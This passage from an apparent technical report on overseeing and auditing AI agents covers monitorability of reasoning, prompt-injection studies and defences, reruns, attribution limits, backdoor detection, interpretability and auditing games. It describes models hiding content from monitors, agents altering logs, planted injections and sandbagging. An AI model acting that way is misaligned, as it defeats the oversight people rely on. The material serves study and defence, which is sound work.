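AISI had reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities, a literature review and their own analysis. They judged that written reasoning was the most informative signal then available to monitors, but was under significant pressure. They also identified more than twenty ways oversight of AI systems as a whole could get worse.

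The alternatives to reading a model's reasoning text all have limits. Monitoring only the agent's actions provides a minimum level of oversight when the harmful action is obvious, such as deleting a backup, but is not enough by itself. Reading the model's activations is promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers can also train models to report their own misconduct, but the reports may be honest only in situations like those in training.

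The experts disagreed about how soon latent reasoning would matter, and AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists this dispute first. If latent reasoning replaces reasoning in text, one of the strongest sources of oversight will disappear. The experts also disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, could prevent harm without readable reasoning.

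The interviews are stronger evidence that these risks are credible than of when they might occur. The likelihood ratings in *Loss of Oversight* are judgements, and "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. AISI also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

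### What AISI measured in December

AISI has since tracked several of these properties while testing models before release. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Ifeng, gives figures and caveats from the report.

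In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps, with difficulty expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier.

Both times are estimates, and they measure the problem's difficulty, not how long the model took. The increase is nearly sevenfold, but the largest figure comes from one model and one kind of task. Forty minutes of competition mathematics may not be equivalent to forty minutes of planning a fraud, which could involve less calculation and more guessing about people. Even so, the result weakens the argument from necessity, because a monitor can no longer assume that a model will write out its working for a problem of this difficulty.

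Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that GPT-6 Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that a new technique for improving the model's performance might also have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes this and denies that the model's thinking has moved into a hidden layer. It says it did not intend the reduction in written reasoning, but a monitor has less reasoning to read either way.

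In a second test, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. An agent that has to hide something is therefore more likely to reveal it in its reasoning over a long task than in a single paragraph.

The models in this test were following explicit instructions, so the result shows that they can leave things out, but not how often they do so unasked. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Some evidence suggests that models also adjust their reasoning without such instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily deceptive, but it gives the monitor less to examine.

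### Keep relying on it, or plan for its loss?

Developers, like AISI, report that newer models are harder to monitor. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

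The argument for continuing to rely on written reasoning is that it still works in situations that matter. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work, their reasoning stayed transparent. METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Long agent tasks can require far more reasoning than a model can do without writing, so an attack that unfolds over several days may leave a lot of planning in the text.

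This evidence has a selection problem, because incidents are easier to discover when the agent's reasoning reveals them. Any agents that misbehaved without writing about it are less likely to have been counted. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misbehavior.

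The view that written reasoning is a temporary signal is the more convincing one, but the text is still worth reading now. A confession in the reasoning is valuable however rare confessions become. Security claims that rely on the absence of confessions, such as "we read 10,000 transcripts and no agent planned to steal anything", are weaker because their strength depends on how much the model could do without writing its reasoning down, and a model update can change this. An assessor who relies on written reasoning should therefore measure monitorability again for each new model version, preferably on tasks like the real ones, and stop relying on the old finding.

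### What the payment agent's reasoning can confirm

Suppose the company recorded the agent's reasoning just before it paid the 40,000 euros on Tuesday:

"Invoice 8841 matches the purchase order. The supplier's account on file ends in 7731. The amount is within my limit, so I will release the payment."

The assessor can check most of this against the trace, which confirms the account number. The agent could have compared the invoice with the purchase order only if it looked the order up or already had it in its input. If the full trace contains neither a lookup nor a copy of the order, the agent did not make the comparison it described, and the assessor has found a fault that the payment record alone would not show.

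Like the trace, the reasoning indicates that the account number came from the supplier record and not from the email. It contains no sign that a fraudster had altered the record, and even perfectly faithful reasoning would have contained none, because the agent had no information about the change.

If the agent had instead written that the email told it to skip the approval step and that it would comply, the company should have stopped the payment immediately, without first establishing whether the email was the real cause, because a false alarm would have required only a phone call.

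The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. Deciding whether to pay one invoice is far easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem, and probably easier than a 6-minute one, so the agent had no need to write out its decision. A phrase in the email could have made the agent less careful without affecting what it wrote. Providers of rented models also often return only a summary of the reasoning, possibly written by another model, and the summary may omit a sentence that the agent did write.

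## Tracing an action back to the inputs that caused it

A sentence in a supplier's email can change what the payment agent does without appearing in its written reasoning. An assessor can test for this by removing the sentence and running the task again. The software around the model can also label data from outsiders and track where it goes, which shows whether an email could have influenced a payment. For simpler systems, such as a filter that scores emails, attribution methods divide the score among the features of the input, but the results are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

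### Prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot, worked this way. The payment agent's assessor needs to know how often such attacks succeed and what they could achieve.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

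Even a 0.5% attack success rate is a poor result if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent 139 emails would have a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A real fraudster who learns from failures would probably need fewer.

These rates describe attacks in general. They don't show whether an injection caused a particular payment.

### Controlled reruns

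Suppose the agent accepted new bank details without the phone call that its instructions require. The supplier's email contained the sentence "Your finance director has already confirmed this by phone." The assessor sets up a duplicate of the system with a fake payment service and runs the task 200 times with the original email. Another 200 runs use a copy in which a neutral sentence of the same length replaces the suspicious one. The agent skips the call in 60 of the first 200 runs and in 4 of the second 200:

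effect = 60/200 − 4/200 = 28 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is about 21 to 35 points, so the sentence clearly makes the agent less careful. If the reruns match the conditions of the original incident, then without the sentence the agent would have made at least (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.30, or 93%, of the calls it skipped.

The comparison runs matter because an agent often behaves differently on a second try even if nothing changes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) takes a failed run, restores the state before one step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It then repeats this with the agent's original action as a placebo, and counts only the difference between the two as the effect of the substitution. Each version gets five continuations, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion about a single case. If an agent takes an action 50% of the time, there is about a 19% chance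 that the action will appear in at most one of five runs.

An assessor can also keep the text and change only its apparent source, for example by moving the sentence from the supplier's email to a message from the accounts team. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning to messages from users, tools or memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If the payment agent obeys the sentence equally often from either source, it probably gives outsiders' claims as much weight as colleagues' claims.

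Removing one input at a time can miss a cause. If the email and its attachment both claim that someone has confirmed the change, removing either may have no effect because the other is enough. The assessor also has to remove both together.

When a run has many steps, the assessor may first need to find the one that led to the bad outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it and calls the refund tool. The call only carries out a decision the agent has already made. Shah's software keeps everything before a chosen step, has the model redo that step and all later ones many times, and counts the bad outcomes. Redoing an early, irrelevant step can also prevent the refund, because the model then redoes the decision to refund too. Shah therefore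 blames the latest step at which redoing still makes a statistically clear difference.

Shah tested this method only on small artificial systems with known causes, and it does not handle real tools with side effects. The usual alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the faulty step. According to Shah, the best method of this kind named the correct step about 14% of the time on one benchmark. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be guessing at the cause from the transcript.

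Reruns depend on restoring the original state exactly, which is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had identical hashes, but they left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

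The final results were the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, and nobody has measured how much such differences matter when a model makes the decisions. An assessor should still first rerun the task unchanged and compare each step with the trace.

The rerun also has to start before the agent read the email, with the database as it was then. If the email led the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent paid an invoice an hour later, the assessor can't test the email's effect by deleting it from the agent's history just before the payment. The changed details would still be in the database.

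In the fraud that used a clerk's stolen password, reruns would quickly show that the email did not cause the misdirected payment. Rewording the email would not change where the money went, while restoring the supplier's old account number would send it to the right place every time.

The same idea can work as a defence while the agent is running. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the user's task would still justify each tool call if outside text could supply facts but not give instructions. This should catch an email that makes an agent forward its mailbox to a stranger. It might miss an email that supplies a false account number for a payment the user requested, because the payment is part of the task and outside text is allowed to supply account numbers.

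### Labels that follow the data

Reruns test only the inputs an assessor thinks to change. Information-flow control covers every input by giving each piece of data a label that stays with it. In the simplest version, a result counts as trusted only if everything that went into it was trusted. The software checks the labels before each tool call and blocks calls that break a policy.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft design called FIDES. One of its policies allows an action with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action. Another protects confidential data by labelling each document with the people who may read it. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one report and Ben, Carla and David may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Carla.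 Labels can also list everyone who could have written the data. A payment's label would then give the assessor a list of suspects, although the list could become very long if the agent had read fifty emails.

Under the first policy, an ordinary agent can no longer pay anyone once it has read a single supplier email. Nobody can tell which parts of the input influenced a model's output, so the software has to treat everything the model writes after reading the email as untrusted. FIDES stores the email as a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. When the main model needs something from the email, a second model with no access to tools reads it and can return an answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold hidden instructions, so a policy can let the main model act on it, although a malicious email could still cause a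 wrong "yes".

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, an old model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded with the policies in force. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
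|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The policies also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so FIDES mostly helps by recovering some of the lost usefulness. It recovers more with a stronger model, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many of the blocked banking tasks would be blocked with any model, because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The policy exists to stop untrusted text from causing payments. The payment agent does similar work, so the company would have to redesign the agent's task. The second model could extract only an invoice number, the agent could take the account number from the supplier database, and a policy could require that number to be trusted.

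The zero in this test depended on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of attacks and must decide which data outsiders can influence. It would probably label its supplier database as trusted, and the fraudster with the clerk's password would then get paid without breaking any policy.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates instructions from data more strictly. A main model writes a complete program from the user's request before it receives any outside data. A second model, which has no tools, processes the outside data, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. An injected instruction can affect which of the program's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a step.

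Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands out tasks to others. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% across five models, with 949 attacks on each. They ran CaMeL without any additional policies, so these results measure the effect of the separation alone. The benefit varied by model. GPT-4.1's attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5.

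*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of undefended agents. But on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. If the payment agent discovers halfway through that an invoice refers to two purchase orders, it can't look up the second one unless its program already allowed for that.

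All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both treated this text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary, with the planted instruction in it, in its message to a third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. No attack succeeded after that, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

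An "untrusted" label shows only that outside data could have influenced an action. A "trusted" label is not completely reliable either, because data can influence a result without being copied into it. Suppose a program sets priority to "low" and changes it to "high" if an email contains the word "urgent". If the word is missing, the priority stays "low" and may keep its trusted label, even though it depends on the email. CaMeL's software misses some flows of this kind. FIDES deliberately does not cover them, because blocking them all would make most agents useless.

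### Dividing a score among features

Suppose the company also runs a filter that gives each incoming email a risk score between 0 and 1. The filter uses two features: whether the email contains a link and whether its wording is urgent.

| Link | Urgent wording | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

An email with both features scores 0.8 more than an email with neither. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides this difference between the features. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order. For feature i out of n features,

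φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. With two features there are two orders:

link = ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.45

wording = ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.35

The values add up to 0.8, as they should, but they don't show how much the score would change if the sender removed a feature. Removing the link would lower the score by 0.7, not 0.45. If the filter blocks emails that score above 0.5, a fraudster can get through by dropping either feature, but the values 0.45 and 0.35 don't establish this.

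The same formula can divide the blame for a failure among the steps of an agent's run. Shah tested it on an artificial failure that happened only if two particular steps out of the three both went wrong. Testing the steps one at a time produced shares for those two that added up to more than the total blame. Their Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, and the third step's was close to zero.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every combination of features, and 30 features have over a billion combinations. SHAP, a widely used program, therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. LIME creates many variations of an input, records their scores, and fits a simple linear formula to them. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Gradient methods instead use the gradient of the score with respect to each input value, so they need white-box access. Integrated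 Gradients, a variant, averages the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one.

These methods often disagree, which an assessor who runs only one of them won't notice. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, compared nine of them on models that detect suspicious system logs, malware and manipulated images, and found large differences in which features the methods marked as important.

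### Attribution as security evidence

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a sanity check for attribution methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and ran the methods again. Some methods produced almost the same highlights as before, so those highlights could not have explained what the network had learned.

A method can pass this check and still mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A linear method treats each feature separately when the model just adds up separate contributions from the features. The theorem also assumes that the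 model could be any function in a rich class, such as neural networks, and that the baseline includes inputs some distance from the one under study.

Suppose two filters score invoices by amount alone, and both give 0.1 to an invoice for 0 euros, the baseline, and 0.6 to one for 5,000 euros. The first filter's score is still rising at 5,000 euros, while the second's peaked at 3,000 euros and is now falling. Any complete method must attribute 0.5 to the amount in both cases, so the assessor can't tell from that value whether a slightly larger invoice would look more or less suspicious.

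The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any rule that uses only the attribution values to decide between two ways the model might respond to a feature,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that the rule correctly flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the behaviour that it correctly leaves unflagged. Each figure is for the model on which it is lowest. Flagging cases by coin toss also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

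This is a worst-case result, and it does not rule out success on simpler models. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients reliably show the effect of very small changes to the input. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all of them. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

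Retraining causes a further problem. Fraudulent emails often contain both links and urgent wording, so two equally accurate filters could rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking that is faithful to each filter may change when the company retrains the filter on the same data, and one that stays the same will be wrong about some filters. ("Complete" here means that the ranking always puts one feature above the other.)

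Simple repeated testing avoids these problems. To find out how the filter treats slightly larger invoices, an assessor can submit some. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries n random values of one feature and raises an alarm if the score changes by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and in the worst case it detects a real dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

where δ is the size of the range tested and L is a known limit on how steeply the score can change. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1% in the score, five trials detect the dependence 92% of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features, and ten features together need about 20,000 trials. That is practical for a small mail filter but expensive for an agent that takes minutes over each task.

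Attribution values are still useful for choosing what to test. A high value for the link is a good reason to remove links from some emails and score them again, but a value near zero does not show that the filter ignores links. People can also manipulate explanations. For example, *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, describes altering an input so that its explanation changes but the model's prediction does not.

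### Flagging backdoors from a classifier's explanations

Some classifiers are language models that return a label and a short written explanation. The explanation may not reflect how the model chose the label, but it can still reveal a backdoor. If an attacker has trained the model to label any email with a certain trigger "safe", its explanation may have little to do with the email's text.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, published in August, turn this into a score. They ask the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, and then calculate

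drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also appear in the input. Clause similarity measures how closely the summary matches the most similar clause. If six of the summary's eight meaningful words appear in the email and the clause similarity is lower, the drift is 0.25. If only one does and the clause similarity is still lower, the drift is 0.875. The auditor sets a threshold for each label from 256 clean examples, and doesn't need the weights or any knowledge of the trigger.

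Liu and Zou planted backdoors in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They used four types of trigger, including rare strings of letters and unrelated sentences, and five datasets: two of film reviews and one each of questions, online comments and news articles. In 37 of the 40 combinations of model, trigger and dataset, fewer than 2% of the inputs with a trigger both got the attacker's label and escaped detection. The false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%. The worst result was for one type of trigger in news articles, where about half the attacks on the Qwen model succeeded undetected, compared with only 1% on the Mistral model.

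These attackers had not tried to evade the audit. In a separate test on the news articles, Liu and Zou trained the Qwen model to give the attacker's label with an explanation that fitted the text. The drift score missed between 69% and 92% of these attacks, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean articles. A second method asks the model for exact quotes, then has it classify the quotes alone, the article without the quotes, and separate parts of the article. This method still missed 46% to 63% of attacks, and it can take 12 queries for each input.

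The second method also relies on the compromised model to check its own evidence. Liu and Zou recommend both methods only for choosing which inputs a person should review, and they don't claim the results extend to other kinds of backdoor or to models that write open-ended text. If the company buys its mail filter from someone who knows about the audit, an email that passes could easily still contain a trigger.

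## Reading the model's internal activity

A compromised model can give a harmless explanation for a harmful decision, but it still has to compute the decision. An assessor who has the weights can record the model's activations during that computation. At each layer, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters represents every token as a list of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 numbers, called an activation vector.

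The four main techniques for interpreting these vectors are linear probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs, and models that describe activations in words. All of them need white-box access, so a company that rents the model behind its payment agent would depend on the provider to run them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe checks an activation vector for one property, such as deception. It takes the vector a and computes

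score = w · a + b

where w holds one weight for each number in a. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and adds the constant b. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

Researchers get the probe's weights, w, from labelled examples. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built deception probes in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by telling a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, giving it true or false statements, and recording its activations. The simplest way to find w is to subtract the average honest activation from the average dishonest one. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 2) for honest and (3, 1) for dishonest, then w would be (2, −1). Setting the offset, b, to −2.5 would give a score of zero halfway between the averages. A new activation of (2.5, 1) would score 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, on the dishonest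 side. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, instead adjusts w and b until the probe separates the labelled examples as well as it can.

Probes need little enough computation to run on every token. Their main weakness is that w picks up any difference between the two sets of examples, not just the property the researchers had in mind. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a detector trained on hate speech may also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. A probe also can't find a problem that nobody thought to collect examples of.

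### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the activation vectors, and train a small network to take each vector apart and rebuild it:

f = max(0, Ea + c)

â = Df + d

Here E, c, D and d are numbers fixed by training, f is a list usually much longer than a, and â is the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

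The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises large or numerous entries in f, so most of them end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The network therefore learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of features. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present.

Features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a label, which is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. One feature of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, has the label "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". Such a feature might indicate that a model has detected an error in its output, or only that it is responding cautiously.

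The concept an assessor is looking for may also have no feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these gaps as unpredictable. The difference a − â is the part of the activation that the features don't explain, and it may be important.

### Attribution graphs

A feature can be active without affecting the output. An attribution graph estimates which features mattered for one particular output. Researchers run the model on a prompt, list the active features at each layer and token, and use gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to later features and to the output. In the simplest version, the effect of feature i on a later quantity y is

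effect ≈ fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ

Researchers then draw the features as points and the larger effects as arrows, which gives one or more paths from the input to the output.

Anthropic used this method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question. When the model wrote its answer, this feature outweighed one for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and then relied on it.

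The arrows are estimates, which researchers test by intervening on the model. For example, they could set the "ends in 91" feature to zero and let the model continue. If the answer changed from 491 to 492, that would support the path in the graph. If it stayed at 491, the model probably had another route to the answer. The test also needs a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, because any large enough change can alter an output.

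A graph leaves out whatever its features fail to capture, and it covers only one output. A graph of Tuesday's payment might show that the account number came from the database, but the company would need a new graph for Wednesday's payment.

### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model under study on about a million examples with known answers. They inserted activation vectors into the copy's processing, next to a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In other examples, the copy had to answer questions about the model's standing instructions, or give the words before or after the passage whose activations were recorded.

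They then tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. But a question can suggest its own answer, so if an assessor asks whether the payment agent distrusts an email, the oracle may give a plausible reply based mostly on the question.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need questions or known answers. Two copies of the model work as a pair. The first turns an activation a into a short description z, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

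‖a − R(z)‖²

The usual measure of quality is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the pair) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

The NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so Anthropic first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model imagined what a language model would be thinking about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that training was unstable without this step. The descriptions may therefore sound insightful partly because both copies were first trained on summaries that sounded insightful.

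NLA descriptions also contain invented content. An NLA applied to a rhyme about a carrot described a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions are more accurate about general themes than about details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well one publicly released NLA captures themes and details, using the second copy of the model as the judge. True descriptions beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. They beat descriptions with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which, with a standard error of 6.7 points, is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test was small and covered only claims about the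 conversation's text, which an assessor can check without the NLA. But if the NLA is this weak on checkable details, an assessor has little reason to trust its details about what a model intends or believes, such as whether the payment agent believes or doubts the supplier's email.

Another objection is that the describing model may guess from the text and ignore the rest of the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides good evidence against this. It used twelve models, each trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs had not been trained on these models, and the prompts were identical, but the descriptions named the right secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also recovered the secret words for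 most of their test models, by describing how the retrained model's activations differed from the original's. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a model was usually better at naming a hidden attribute, such as a writer's native language, from the descriptions than from the original text.

The descriptions therefore contain information from the activations, mixed with invented details. Generating them also takes a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens.

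### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden trait and other teams try to discover it. The organisers know what the trait is, which they would not for an ordinary model.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. Its researchers trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases and conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Deeper access helped, but the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reading activations and how much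 from searching the training data.

Later experiments with AI auditors help separate them. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Both internal tools and a search of the training data were important. But a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training text had included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

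Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This depended on the NLA reading the right layer. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer included individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but never the idea of exploiting a reward model. Auditors who could search the early training documents often found the invented study almost immediately without an NLA.

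#### Detecting deliberate underperformance

AISI's game, published in December 2025, was about sandbagging, in which a model hides abilities during a test. Safety decisions often depend on what a model can do, so a sandbagging model might be released with too few safeguards.

The attacking team prepared five models. Cedar, a large model, imitated a much smaller one on many kinds of test unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were harmless, but the attackers gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages.

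In the first phase, the defenders had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

AISI counts ten detection methods in the study, some of which the researchers tried only after the game.

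| Method | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Looked for suspicious mistakes | Missed Cedar and flagged harmless models |
| Prompting | Tried instructions that might raise scores | Harmless models often improved as much |
| User persona | Had the model write as if it were the user | No useful confessions |
| Deception probes | Scored activations for deception | Correctly high for Cedar, with false alarms elsewhere |
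| Sandbagging probes | Trained probes on a model told to underperform | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing | Added random noise to the weights | Unreliable, with small gains on harmless behaviour too |
| Sparse autoencoders | Inspected the strongest features | Some suspicious features, but a risk of false alarms |
| Training on the same test | Trained on one correct answer | Restored both sandbaggers, but sometimes improved harmless models |
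| Training on other tests | Checked whether gains carried over | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training against refusals | Taught models to comply with requests | No improvement |

Deception probes would have improved the defenders' predictions in the first phase if the defenders had trusted them more, because Cedar's scores were high across many tests. The defenders had reason to be careful, since double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and Oak's probe never worked properly. Training on a single correct answer was more useful than the probes. It would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the defenders ran out of time to try it.

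The results don't give general detection rates, because the game had only one defending team and a handful of models. The rules also favoured the probes by barring the attackers from training their models to evade internal detectors directly. However, the game was unusually hard for the defenders because the attackers had trained the sandbagging directly into the models, which therefore did not need to reason about when to do it. A model that decides for itself to underperform might leave more evidence in its activations or written reasoning.

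#### Internal tools against questioning

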